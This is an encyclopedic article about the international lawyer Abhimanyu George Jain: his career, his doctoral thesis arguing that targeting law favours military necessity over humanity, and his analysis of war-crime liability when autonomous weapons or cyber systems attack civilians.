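# Abhimanyu George Jain: career and work on the law of targeting and autonomous weapons

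## Education, posts and the route to autonomous weapons

Abhimanyu George Jain is an international lawyer who studies the rules on who and what armed forces may attack. He earned his doctorate in Geneva in 2023 and then became a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In his thesis, which won a Swiss prize in 2024, he disputes the usual account of how the law weighs military need against humanity. He has also written on autonomous weapons. In a 2021 chapter, he examined who can be convicted of a war crime when an autonomous system attacks civilians. In a 2023 article, he examined when a mistaken attack breaks the law.

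Jain finished the thesis before he joined the ICRC. In a 2023 Graduate Institute interview, *Balancing military necessity and humanity in the law of targeting*, he said that the thesis's conclusions do not necessarily reflect the ICRC's positions.

### The legal background

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. It binds every side equally, whoever started the fighting. A separate body of law, built around the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all. Jain's main subject is the law of targeting, the part of IHL that determines "who or what can be attacked, when and how", as he put it in another interview, the Graduate Institute's *Critical Analysis of the Law of Targeting Wins the SNIS Award 2024* (2024).

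Under the rule of distinction, a party to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attack on a military objective can be lawful even when the commander expects it to kill civilians nearby, provided the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

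A state or armed group that breaks these rules bears "belligerent responsibility". A soldier or commander faces prosecution only if the attack was also a war crime, which requires a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge by default. An army can therefore break the law through an attack for which no court could convict anybody. States still have duties to punish individuals. The ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) explains that parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must give their courts jurisdiction over "grave breaches", the violations that the treaties single out for prosecution, whatever the suspect's nationality.

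An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This is a working definition, since there is no agreed legal one. Paola Gaeta and Marta Bo, in their *Introduction* to a special issue of the Journal of International Criminal Justice, cite a count of at least twelve definitions and decline to choose among them, because the problem of responsibility does not depend on the choice. Their contributors deal mostly with weapons that use artificial intelligence to detect, track and engage targets. They also discuss software that recommends targets to a human who then decides. Responsibility is still a problem there, because people tend to defer to a machine's advice, which is known as automation bias.

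According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022), nobody disputes that humans must keep responsibility for such weapons, because no one can hold a machine accountable. It is harder to determine which human is responsible. If the system strikes civilians and nobody intended or foresaw it, there may be an unlawful attack but no person with the mens rea for a war crime, which lawyers call a responsibility gap.

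### From trade and investment to the conduct of hostilities

Early in his career, Jain worked as a management consultant at McKinsey & Company and as a corporate lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, an international law firm, according to the Graduate Institute's profile from his doctoral years, *Abhimanyu George Jain*. He also advised the Indian government on investment arbitration, in which foreign investors bring claims against a state before a tribunal instead of its own courts. He is admitted to practise in India and in England and Wales, and has been a visiting lecturer at the Swiss School for International Relations and the National Law School of India University.

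His first publications were on economic law. In 2013 he wrote about counterclaims in investment arbitration, which a state brings against the investor suing it, and about the duty to "remove" the effects of a harmful subsidy under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. A 2014 article dealt with regulating financial derivatives through the WTO. *“Economy of Use” in the 1997 UN Convention on Shared Watercourses*, also from 2014, interprets an ambiguous phrase in the convention's list of factors for deciding whether a state is using a shared watercourse fairly. Jain read the phrase as a duty to avoid needless waste and to be as efficient as a state's resources allow. He thought this reading clearer but still less demanding than one might wish.

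Jain published two other articles in 2014, on the existence and the security of states. Notices of them from that April and July list his affiliations as the High Court of Delhi and Georgetown University's law school. In *The 21st Century Atlantis* (2014), for the Stanford Journal of International Law, Jain considered what happens to the Maldives if the sea covers it. International law makes territory a condition of statehood, so a country could lose its legal existence because of climate change to which it had contributed almost nothing.

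Jain argued that a state would not lose its statehood if its land physically disappeared. He reasoned that territory matters less to states than it used to, and that an established state may not need it to continue. International law does not address the extinction of a state in this way, equity favours the state's survival, and other governments would go on recognising it for political reasons. The last ground is the most fragile, because governments can withdraw recognition. A landless state would have to acquire new territory or live without any, and Jain saw large practical obstacles to both. He expected such states to keep their legal status for a time and then, probably, to cease to exist in fact.

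Jain's other article, *Rationalising International Law Rules on Self-Defence* (2014), is about the use of force. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack, but it is unclear how this applies when an enemy makes many small attacks instead of one large one. Under the "pin-prick" doctrine, the state may respond to a continuing pattern of attacks, because the pattern is objective proof of a future threat. Jain supported the doctrine because he thought the Charter's system of collective security had failed, leaving states with rules too restrictive for the dangers they face. He also cited wide support for the doctrine among states and courts, and thought it would weaken the Charter less than a right of pre-emptive self-defence would.

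Here Jain was willing to loosen a legal limit on force for the sake of security. In the thesis he defended nine years later, he objected to how far the law of targeting defers to military need. The two positions concern different bodies of law and are compatible, but their emphasis is very different.

He kept writing about international law in general for some years. From 2014 to 2018 he wrote quarterly reports on Indian state practice for the Indian Journal of International Law. In 2015 he published a case note on the maritime dispute between Peru and Chile, and an article on whether courts in any country may hear civil claims over certain wrongs committed abroad. The profile also lists chapters on India's 2015 model investment treaty and on the secession of Bangladesh.

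Jain's doctorate at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in Geneva was on the law of targeting. Andrew Clapham supervised it, and Jain defended it in May 2023 before a committee that included Clapham and Frédéric Mégret of McGill University, with Gaeta presiding.

By then he was writing about war crimes. In a post listed on his author page at EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, he discussed the ICC's appeal judgment in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander. The issue was whether a war crime that the Rome Statute defines as an "attack" must be linked to actual fighting. IHL has traditionally separated the rules on the conduct of hostilities, known as Hague law, from the rules that protect people already in a belligerent's power, known as Geneva law. A narrow reading of "attack" covers only acts of combat, while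 a wide one may also cover violence against people or buildings that an armed force already controls. With Gaeta he also wrote a chapter on the intended and unintended consequences of enforcing IHL by prosecuting individuals.

### The Geneva project on autonomous weapons

Jain worked on autonomous weapons through a project led by Gaeta, a professor of international law at the Graduate Institute. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the project, which ran from July 2018 to June 2022 under the title *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and War Crimes: Who is to Bear Criminal Responsibility?* Jain and Bo were research associates throughout. Alessandra Spadaro was a research associate for six months, and Victoria Priori was a research assistant for a year. Jain's 2021 chapter came out during the project.

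The team concentrated on the person who uses an autonomous weapon and on the operator of a "mixed" system, in which human and machine share the targeting decision. According to the Graduate Institute's description of the project, the risk of a responsibility gap is greatest in these cases because the human will probably lack criminal intent and the causal link between the human's actions and the wrongful harm is likely to be missing.

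Bo, writing for the Graduate Institute on the project's behalf, explained the difficulty of establishing intent. Some war crimes have their own mental requirements in addition to the Rome Statute's default. The crime of attacking civilians, for instance, requires that the attack be intentional, and the grave breaches in the First Additional Protocol must be "wilful". A commander who launches a weapon expecting it to attack enemy soldiers does not obviously meet either requirement if it attacks civilians instead. Command responsibility, which holds superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, does not easily solve this problem because a human subordinate must first have committed a crime.

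Governments at the United Nations talks on these weapons had agreed that human control over lethal force was essential. Bo asked how such control would translate into mens rea. Control can exist without mens rea, because an operator may supervise a weapon attentively and still not intend the strike that turns out to be unlawful.

The project began with individual guilt, but the researchers extended it to the responsibility of states because war crimes are closely related to breaches of IHL by the warring parties. They also brought in technology, ethics and the psychology of people working with machines, partly through a podcast, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: 10 things we want to know*. Members of the team interviewed an expert in each of its ten episodes. The Graduate Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) names Gaeta, Bo, Jain and Spadaro as the hosts.

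The series began in July 2021, and the Geneva Academy's *New Podcast Series Hosted by Professor Gaeta* (2021) lists an episode every other Wednesday until December. Subjects included what autonomy means in a weapon and the human rights questions that police use of autonomous weapons would raise. In the third episode, the international lawyer Marco Sassòli discussed whether these weapons can comply with international humanitarian law. Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School spoke in the Graduate Institute's sixth episode about who is responsible for violations.

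The team published most of its other results as articles and blog posts. The special issue that Gaeta and Bo edited began after the pandemic forced them to cancel an expert meeting in Geneva in 2020. They invited some of the experts to write on assigned topics instead. The contributors met twice online and then discussed advanced drafts at a workshop in Geneva in November 2022.

Several contributors looked for a human who might be answerable. Gaeta examined whether an unintended strike on a protected target counts as an act of the weapon's user. Bo wrote about people who could stop an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon but fail to do so, which is one reason she wanted humans to remain able to intervene throughout the targeting process. Spadaro considered the liability of superiors. Thomas Weigend discussed the proposal to make the weapons themselves criminally liable. Jain's article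 was broader than most of these. He analysed mistaken attacks in general, which soldiers made long before autonomous weapons existed, and then applied his analysis to those weapons.

### The ICRC and its commentaries

By September 2023 Jain was working at the ICRC, on the team revising its commentaries on the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. The Swiss National Science Foundation had also awarded him a two-year postdoctoral grant for a project on how international law uses dates to shape time. He deferred the grant and never took it up, though he said in July 2024 that he would like to return to the subject. He is also an associate editor of the European Journal of International Law and has written introductions to its new issues.

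An ICRC commentary explains a treaty article by article, drawing on the text, the drafting history, court decisions and what states have done since. It does not bind governments. Its value to a military lawyer or a judge depends on the quality of its reasoning and sources, some of which come from the ICRC's own archives. The ICRC has been updating the series since 2011. In October 2025 it released the new commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in war and under occupation. *Protecting civilians in good faith*, a post by the head of the project, Jean-Marie Henckaerts (2025), presents the commentary, which took five years, as a practical guide to applying the Convention. Jain wrote *A thematic overview of the updated ICRC Commentary on Geneva Convention IV* with Henckaerts and four others, and is named first. The article covers nine of the commentary's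 themes, including technological change, internment and accountability.

Jain and Ellen Policinski, another ICRC legal adviser, also wrote a post for EJIL: Talk! about a problem of method that the commentary raised. *Subsequent practice in the ICRC’s updated Commentary on GC IV* concerns duties that many states have ignored for decades. They wrote in their personal capacity, according to EJIL: Talk!'s author note, *Abhimanyu George Jain and Ellen Policinski*.

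Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about what a treaty means. Jain and Policinski followed the reading of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law. On that reading, conduct counts only if it expresses a position on the treaty's meaning and all the parties share that position, although some scholars dispute the need for all parties to agree. Practice that doesn't meet these requirements can still serve as a supplementary aid to interpretation, and practice alone is never conclusive.

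They tested this on two sets of provisions. Article 146 requires states to make grave breaches a crime, search for suspects and prosecute or extradite them. Information on national legislation exists for at least 125 of the 196 parties, but a number of states have not complied and prosecutions remain rare. The commentary concludes that the duty is as strict as ever. Some states comply, and some have demanded compliance from others, including in two cases at the International Court of Justice. States also often prosecute the same conduct under the broader heading of war crimes, which gives little sign that they think the duty has lapsed.

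The commentary treats the system in Articles 9 and 11, by contrast, as having become optional. These articles provide for "protecting powers", neutral states that look after the interests of a party to the conflict and supervise how the Convention is applied, or for substitutes where there is none. The text reads as compulsory, but only five appointments under Article 9 are known. Jain and Policinski gave three reasons in support of the commentary's view. First, when negotiating the 1977 Additional Protocols, many states treated failures to appoint protecting powers as faults in the system and not as breaches. Second, states can still appoint protecting powers if they wish, and must still ensure that the Convention has effective supervision. Third, the ICRC has meanwhile taken over many of the tasks.

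Their case on grave breaches is the stronger of the two. To explain the absence of protecting powers, they cite the difficulty of finding an acceptable neutral, the cost, and the fear of seeming to recognise an enemy. These are practical and political motives, which under the Commission's test do not amount to an interpretation of the treaty. The 1977 negotiations provide some of the missing evidence, but they show the view of "many" parties, not all, and they produced a new article meant to make the appointment of protecting powers mandatory. The optional reading therefore depends heavily on the lack of opposing practice and on the ICRC's success as a substitute.

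## The doctoral thesis: does the law balance military necessity and humanity?

Lawyers usually describe the law of targeting as a balance between military necessity and humanity. Military necessity is an army's claim that it may do what it must to defeat the enemy, and humanity is the concern to spare people suffering. The idea goes back at least to 1907, when the states that drafted the Hague Convention on land warfare wrote in its preamble that they wanted to diminish the evils of war "as far as military requirements permit".

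On this view, states do most of the balancing when they agree on a rule. A commander cannot later plead necessity to excuse breaking it, because the drafters have already allowed for what armies need. A few rules leave some of the balancing to the commander, such as proportionality, which forbids excessive harm to civilians, and Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids an occupying army to destroy property unless military operations make this "absolutely necessary".

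In *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law: Preserving the Delicate Balance*, the American scholar Michael Schmitt (2010) traced military necessity from its older use as a justification to the modern idea of a balance. According to *On target*, a later article on targeting, the law works only while that balance holds. If lawyers misstate or misapply the rules, innocent people may suffer and states may become less willing to apply the law. Lawyers who push too hard to protect civilians could therefore leave them less protected.

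Jain denies that the law balances military necessity and humanity. He publicly defended his thesis, "Fig Leaf", on 11 May 2023, according to the Graduate Institute's *Fig Leaf*. He chose the subject because he kept encountering the idea of balance in debates about targeting but found very little analysis of what it meant or how anyone achieved it.

### Studying how lawyers argue

Jain thought it impossible to test the standard view by defining military necessity and humanity and then seeing how much of each the rules contain. In his view, people make law through a political process as they interpret and apply it, rather than finding it already "out there". In his Graduate Institute research profile, he called military necessity, humanity and balance "empty signifiers", terms with no fixed content that acquire a meaning only when someone uses them in a particular dispute.

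He therefore studied the arguments that lawyers commonly make when they disagree about a targeting rule, and asked what each appeal to necessity or humanity achieves. He sensibly concentrated on forms of argument that few people dispute, because extreme legal opinions would show only that some governments abuse the law. Bad faith would not explain the same tilt in arguments that all sides accept.

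Two Nuremberg judgments, which are not Jain's example, show how much can depend on how a court uses the concept of military necessity. German forces laid waste to northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. The International Military Tribunal convicted Alfred Jodl, but a later American tribunal acquitted another general, Lothar Rendulic, of the same devastation because he had honestly believed that military necessity required it. *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an Articles of War tribute to a British scholar of the law of war, says the two trials produced different verdicts on essentially the same conduct, yet it treats the balance as something practitioners can calibrate. The verdicts don't settle whether they can, since the judges may have agreed about what necessity means and differed about what each man knew.

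If humanity has no fixed content, it is hard for Jain to say that the law gives it too little weight, because he has no standard to measure it against. He can answer that he is comparing effects, such as whose argument prevails and who bears the risk. But to call those effects a failure of humanity, he needs some idea of what people in a war zone are owed, and he draws that idea from their rights.

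### Four ways in which military need prevails

Jain calls the first an "epistemic privilege". Armies know, or claim to know, what fighting requires, and this lets military practice set the limits of what anyone can ask for in the name of humanity. It also shields operations from civilian scrutiny.

Suppose a missile destroys a block of flats and kills thirty people (the example is not Jain's). Investigators can document the damage and the deaths, but proportionality depends on the harm and advantage the commander expected before firing, and the evidence of those expectations is in the army's files. Stephen Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, notes that the United Nations and civil society groups often cannot see this targeting data and so frequently judge attacks by their effects. Military lawyers can then reply that effects alone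 do not prove a breach. Hitoshi Nasu (2025) attributes such disagreements to two ways of applying the law. Armed forces build the rules into training and supervision so that soldiers follow them in combat, while outside reviewers use them to evaluate operations afterwards, and the two groups reason differently.

There is good reason to judge commanders by what they knew, since a careful decision can still turn out badly. But this does not require the army to withhold the evidence. States could agree to disclose targeting records after a strike, or courts could draw conclusions from a refusal to produce them. The privilege is easier to criticise as a rule about who must produce which evidence than as a rule about what commanders must know.

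The second mechanism, Jain argues, is that lawyers confuse what armies would like to do with the legal doctrine of military necessity, which erodes existing protections. The dispute over "war-sustaining" targets may be an example, though he does not give it in his summaries. Under the First Additional Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action. The United States reads this test as covering economic assets that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as the oil trucks and cash stores of the Islamic State group. An army's interest in cutting off its enemy's income does not show what the treaty means, but if enough lawyers accept it as a reason for the broader reading, a large part of a country's economy becomes open to attack.

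Janina Dill (2015), in *Legitimate targets?*, found a similar shift in American bombing. She contrasts a "logic of sufficiency", under which armies attack only what they must to overcome the enemy's forces, with a "logic of efficiency", under which they attack whatever will achieve the war's aims soonest. According to Dill, the law prescribes sufficiency, yet as the United States used international law more in its air wars, its targeting came to follow efficiency. This supports Jain's suspicion that more law need not mean more restraint. But Dill thinks the law gives an answer and that American practice departed from it, whereas Jain doubts that legal concepts have any settled meaning apart from practice.

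Jain's third claim is that the law systematically favours the armed soldier over the helpless civilian. In an example that is again not his, a platoon is under fire from a sniper in an apartment building with residents inside. The commander can send soldiers up the stairs, where some of them may die, or call in an air strike, which will probably kill residents. The law requires "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, and the commander can argue that a precaution is not feasible if it puts the platoon in serious danger. The more weight that argument is given, the more of the risk shifts from the soldiers to the residents.

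Scholars disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept. Bohrer and Osiel set out three positions in *Proportionality in Military Force*. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's code of military ethics, put the safety of soldiers first. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer gave priority to civilians of every nationality, and the legal philosopher David Luban valued all lives equally, military and civilian. This disagreement suggests that the law permits commanders to favour their own troops but does not clearly require it. Jain himself has sometimes presented the claim only as a possibility. Permission may be enough for his argument, because commanders who are free to choose will usually protect their own troops.

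The last mechanism is the "logic of the lesser evil", by which humanity becomes a check on military necessity instead of a counterweight to it. The air war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, which Jain's summaries do not mention, shows how this can happen. *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) reports that military commanders called it the most precise air campaign in history and that American officials said they had met or exceeded the law's requirements. Credible reporting nevertheless corroborated that coalition strikes killed thousands of civilians. Once officials compare a precise strike with indiscriminate bombing, which is less humane, they can present the strike as an achievement of humanitarian law, and the question of whether to bomb at all drops out of the discussion. However, precise bombing does kill fewer people, and any critic of this reasoning has to give that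 fact its full weight.

### Concessions and rights

Jain traces these limits to a view of humanity as charity. On this view, soldiers have a duty to be merciful, but the people who benefit have no right to that mercy. People also give charity out of what they can spare, so an army's own needs come first and determine how much mercy it can show.

Jain concludes from this that the protections in the law of targeting do not really constrain military necessity. He sees them as concessions that make the pursuit of military aims easier and more respectable, with humanity as the "fig leaf" of his title. His four mechanisms, if he has described them correctly, show that military need usually prevails. The claim that humanitarian rules serve to legitimise war needs separate evidence, because a rule could be a weak but genuine limit that armies also find useful for their reputation.

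Jain told the Graduate Institute that the law's underlying problem is an approach to regulating the battlefield that puts military practicability ahead of everything else. He considers this more fundamental than critics' frequent complaints that states will not accept stricter rules or that nobody enforces the existing ones. The thesis implies that new rules and new means of enforcement will not help while lawyers go on drafting and applying the rules in the same way.

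Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, diagnoses the problem differently. In an article she discussed on the Just Security podcast, she wrote that the law's protective purpose is too often set aside and its rules "turned on their head", with people citing the absence of clear violations to justify the death and destruction the law was meant to prevent. On her account, the rules are sound and lawyers should return to interpreting them in light of their purpose. Jain, writing as a scholar before he joined the ICRC, could hardly separate the rules from their interpretation so cleanly, because if interpretation makes the law, a widespread bad interpretation is a defect in the law itself.

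David Luban suggested in a 2013 article that the concept of military necessity left room for reform. He described military and humanitarian lawyers as two communities, one starting from the needs of armies and the other from human dignity and human rights. They disagree about what the rules mean and about which sources and methods could settle their disagreement. Luban argued that assessments of military necessity should include civilian interests. A military lawyer could then accept stronger protection for civilians without giving up military necessity as a starting point. If he is right, the bias that Jain describes comes partly from too narrow an idea of necessity, and better legal argument could correct some of it.

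### Would states accept a stricter law?

Jain wants lawyers to assert the interests of humanity aggressively and to stop censoring themselves based on what they expect armies to find practicable. In his interviews he describes this approach but doesn't propose a particular rule, so it is hard to say how much it would change in the case of the sniper, for instance.

Defenders of the balance can answer that states make the law and armies have to carry it out. If the rules seem unworkable, governments will refuse to sign them or soldiers will ignore them, and civilians may lose the protection they now have. *On target* warns of this loss of support. Many philosophers who think the present laws of war are morally indefensible still expect that stricter laws would not win wide agreement, and that trying to impose them would damage the law's authority.

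Jain finds it understandable that lawyers consider what states will tolerate, and he concedes that humanity cannot override military necessity altogether, since the law permits war. But he argues that this does not allow necessity to override humanity. Armies depend on humanity too, because deference to humanitarian concerns makes their operations legitimate and easier to carry out. Advocates for civilians can use that dependence to demand more in return.

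The history of anti-personnel mines offers some support to both sides. In 1997 a large group of states agreed to ban the mines, which armies had long found useful, after a campaign focused on the suffering of civilians. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. Humanitarian pressure can lead governments to give up weapons their generals want to keep, but governments may reverse that decision if they seriously fear invasion.

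Jain's reply also depends on an audience that can withhold its approval. American officials defended the campaign against ISIS as lawful and careful, which suggests that they valued such approval. Advocates have much less leverage over a government that does not care about its reputation abroad. And if outsiders cannot see the targeting records, an army can keep its legitimacy by saying that it complied. The privilege of knowledge that Jain identifies therefore hinders his own remedy, and advocates would probably have to win more disclosure before they could bargain for much else.

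### Prize and publication

The Swiss Network for International Studies (SNIS) gave the thesis its 2024 award for the best doctoral thesis at a Swiss university on a subject related to international studies. According to SNIS, the prize is worth 10,000 Swiss francs. The criteria in SNIS's *Our Awards* require findings to be relevant to the work of international organisations. Jain told the Graduate Institute that he was especially pleased by the recognition of the thesis's interdisciplinarity and policy relevance.

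He said in the same July 2024 interview that parts of the thesis were available on SSRN, an online archive of research papers, and that he was turning the whole thesis into a monograph in his personal capacity. The full thesis was under embargo until July 2026.

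## Who can be convicted when an autonomous system attacks civilians

Two years before he defended his thesis, Jain published a chapter on whether a court could convict anyone of a war crime when an autonomous system attacks civilians. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021) appeared in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia. An autonomous cyber capability is software for cyber operations that acts and responds to its surroundings without step-by-step human direction. The volume's editors, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get into the plant's network, but then altered data without instructions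 from its makers.

Jain considers only attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and only trials at the ICC. He assumes that an armed conflict exists and that the cyber operation counts as an attack under IHL. He notes that a fuller study would include national courts.

A prosecutor would first have to find out who launched the operation, which is often difficult. The prosecutor would then face the responsibility gap that the Geneva project studied, because software may have chosen or recommended the target. Jain argues that the seriousness of these obstacles varies from case to case, so a court could sometimes convict, though he does not claim to remove either one. Where a court could not convict, he thinks the state or armed group should usually be held responsible for the attack instead.

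### Finding the person behind the attack

Investigators can seldom trace a cyber-attack with complete certainty. When the suspect is a state, some lawyers would accept a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the state is more likely than not responsible. The International Criminal Court cannot convict anyone on that standard, because the Rome Statute requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Jain replies that the criminal standard of proof is less demanding in practice than its reputation suggests. People who put a number on it usually say 90–95% certainty, but in principle the prosecution only has to eliminate every reasonable alternative. He cites research finding that juries often convict when they think the probability of guilt is between 50% and 75%. He also cites Nancy Combs, who reviewed trial transcripts from international courts for Rwanda, Sierra Leone and East Timor. She found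 many serious weaknesses in the evidence behind convictions, including heavy reliance on defendants' membership of an organisation in place of proof of what they did.

ICC judges also disagree about how to assess evidence. Some test each piece separately and discard whatever is unreliable before deciding whether the rest proves a fact. Others weigh all the evidence together, which makes it easier to meet the standard of proof. Jain thinks any standard of proof reflects a social choice about whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty. He says he is not recommending a lower standard.

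His evidence shows that courts sometimes convict on weak proof, but it is less helpful on cyber-attacks. Investigators may trace a cyber operation to a server or a military unit but no further. If judges then convicted a member of the unit because they belonged to it, they would repeat the practice Combs criticised. Better evidence would help prosecutors more than a flexible standard. In a paper that follows a new policy on cyber-enabled crimes from the ICC prosecutor's office, Chatham House (2026) recommends more training for investigators, prosecutors and judges, and facilities to preserve and authenticate large amounts of digital evidence.

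### The missing guilty mind

Even if investigators identify the right person, the prosecution must still prove that the accused deliberately launched an attack on a target that he or she knew to be civilian. It does not have to prove that the attack had any particular result.

Soldiers who release software knowing and intending that it will attack civilians can be guilty in the ordinary way, while those who had no reason to distrust the software have done nothing culpable. The responsibility gap concerns soldiers who had some reason to expect such an attack but were not certain of it. They may have been negligent, because they overlooked a risk they should have noticed, or reckless, because they consciously took an unjustified one. Civil-law systems have a related category, dolus eventualis, for people who accept that the harm may occur. None of these states of mind amounts to intent and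 knowledge.

Jain distinguishes between deploying an autonomous system and relying on one. A soldier who deploys a system lets it carry out the attack, and a court has to judge the decision to release it. A soldier who relies on a system carries out the attack personally, using the system's analysis or choice of target, and a court has to judge the decision to trust it. Automation bias or too much information at once may lead the soldier to trust the system. The responsibility gap is less obvious with reliance, but Jain thinks it is just as significant, because people can trust a machine recklessly without knowing that the target is civilian.

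By 2021 Jain thought the idea of a "killer robot" with no human involved was increasingly obsolete. He made an exception for defensive cyber software, which the emerging agreement on human control of weapons did not clearly cover.

### How a court could infer intent

Because courts cannot observe a state of mind and defendants seldom confess, judges infer intent from what the accused did and from the circumstances. Jain gives the example of someone who stabs another person in the stomach. A reasonable person would recognise that the wound could be fatal, so the court presumes that the attacker recognised it too. Since the attacker stabbed the victim anyway, the court also presumes an intention to kill. Evidence that the attacker did not recognise the danger or did not intend to kill can rebut these presumptions.

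When a soldier uses an autonomous system, the court would first ask what a reasonable military commander in the soldier's position would have foreseen, a standard that also helps to determine whether an attack broke IHL. Judges would consider the system's record and known limits, the setting in which the soldier used it and the precautions the soldier took. If every reasonable commander would have seen that an attack on a civilian target was virtually certain, the court would presume that the soldier saw it too. From that knowledge, it would presume that the soldier intended the attack, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

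Jain finds that, in the ICC's judgments on attacks against civilians, the test is what the soldier "must have known", meaning that ignorance was practically impossible. This is stricter than testing what the soldier "should have known", which would allow a court to convict a soldier for carelessness if a careful person would have found out. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had used both tests.

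One of his main examples comes from the ICTY's trial of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps besieged Sarajevo. On 5 February 1994 a shell hit the city's Markale market. After examining expert evidence, the judges found that the shell came from territory the corps controlled and that the attackers had aimed it at the market. They noted that there were no military targets nearby and concluded that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly. The judges used the method Jain describes, but the ICTY accepted recklessness for this crime and the ICC does not. Jain acknowledges the difference and uses the case only to show how judges establish a state of mind.

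The ICC judges who tried Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, said that a court may infer intent to attack civilians from factors such as the methods of the attack and the number and status of the victims. They also said that knowing a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", in the Rome Statute's words, means being virtually certain of it, so that the person finds it almost impossible to imagine that it will not follow. In the Ntaganda case, the trial judges required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the victim was a fighter.

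The Ntaganda passage is Jain's best support, because it measures knowledge by what a reasonable person could have believed. However, it concerns the status of people whom human attackers had chosen as targets, and predicting what a machine will choose is harder. The Katanga passage describes what the accused actually foresaw, so it gives less support to presumed knowledge. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, cites the same judgment as confirmation that the Statute excludes recklessness and dolus eventualis.

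Jain concedes that both courts usually had more direct evidence. The Ntaganda judges, for instance, relied on an order they understood as a call to attack the whole Lendu community, including civilians. A prosecutor is unlikely to find such an order when a software failure caused the attack.

Article 67 of the Rome Statute also limits presumptions, because it protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof or "onus of rebuttal". Judges may treat the circumstances as evidence of what a soldier actually knew, but they cannot require the soldier to disprove that knowledge. Jain's argument is least likely to conflict with this rule if courts use the reasonable commander standard only as a guide to what the real soldier knew.

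### How sure does the soldier have to be?

Suppose an officer releases a program to find and disable the computers that run an enemy's air defences. The program picks its own targets, and tests suggest that it will also attack the life-support systems of a civilian hospital. (The example is not Jain's.) If the officer is certain that it will attack the hospital, she has the necessary knowledge. The Statute also treats a person as intending a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

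If she is 95% sure, a strict reading would acquit her because she is not certain. Jain discusses soldiers who are 99%, 95% or 90% sure, and thinks this reading is too rigid for criminal law. The court could not measure her confidence anyway. It would study the test reports, and if the program had attacked hospital systems in almost every test, the court could find that she must have known.

If the officer puts the chance of an attack on the hospital at 60%, a figure that Jain does not use, she thinks an attack is more likely than not. But if the reports are just as uncertain, a reasonable commander could read them and still think that the program might spare the hospital. The officer has taken a terrible risk with patients' lives, but a court could not say that she must have known the program would attack the hospital. On Jain's argument, the ICC should acquit her.

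A court other than the ICC might convict. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who uses an autonomous weapon in a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon destroys a school. Coco argues that the general could be guilty as a perpetrator if the applicable law accepts recklessness. The ICTY's case law does, and so does the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the grave breach of attacking civilians. Jain discusses only the ICC, so he leaves open whether a national court could convict the officer who was 60% sure.

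His test also favours commanders who use systems that nobody fully understands. If the developers cannot explain the software's choices, a prosecutor will struggle to show that a commander must have foreseen them. Zamani raises a similar problem with command responsibility, which can rest on what a superior should have known. He doubts that the idea of presumed knowledge still makes sense when commanders do not understand the systems they use.

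A program's poor record would partly solve this problem, because an officer who does not know how the program works may still know that it has attacked hospitals before. Deliberate ignorance is harder to deal with. Jain notes that English law treats some people who choose not to inquire as if they knew the truth, and that some commentators think the drafters of the Rome Statute cannot have meant to exclude such cases.

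### Does this turn recklessness into intent?

Jain accepts that, in the most extreme cases, his approach lets courts convict reckless soldiers of a crime that requires intent. He argues that courts have long worked this way and that the accused can still challenge the inference of intent. He also sees no natural boundary between intent and recklessness, because it is hard to justify treating a soldier who is 95% sure so differently from one who is completely sure.

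This last reply is limited because, although the boundary may be vague, 60% is far from certainty. Jain himself needs some boundary, because he confines the inference to cases in which a reasonable commander would have been virtually certain.

Jain also says that he is describing what courts do without endorsing it, and he acknowledges serious concerns about fairness. This makes his argument less reassuring, because if the practice is unfair, judges ought to abandon it, and the responsibility gap would then be as wide as before. In a footnote he suggests that the greater difficulty may be political. International courts have usually found ways around legal barriers to convicting the people they try, but bringing soldiers from technologically advanced states to trial at all is much harder.

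He expects the ICC to hear mainly extreme cases, because it may only take cases of sufficient gravity. The judges assess gravity by the scale and nature of the crimes, how the perpetrators committed them and their effect on victims. An army that kept using a program after repeated attacks on hospitals would probably meet this requirement, and its commanders could hardly claim ignorance. But a single malfunction might kill hundreds without anyone having foreseen it, so the scale of the harm would be very weak evidence of what the commander knew.

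### Why Jain turns to the state

In the remaining cases, Jain would rely on belligerent responsibility. It is easier to establish, because a state or armed group can breach IHL through an unreasonable mistake without intending to attack civilians. The claimant has to identify the responsible side, not the individual soldier, and faces a lower standard of proof.

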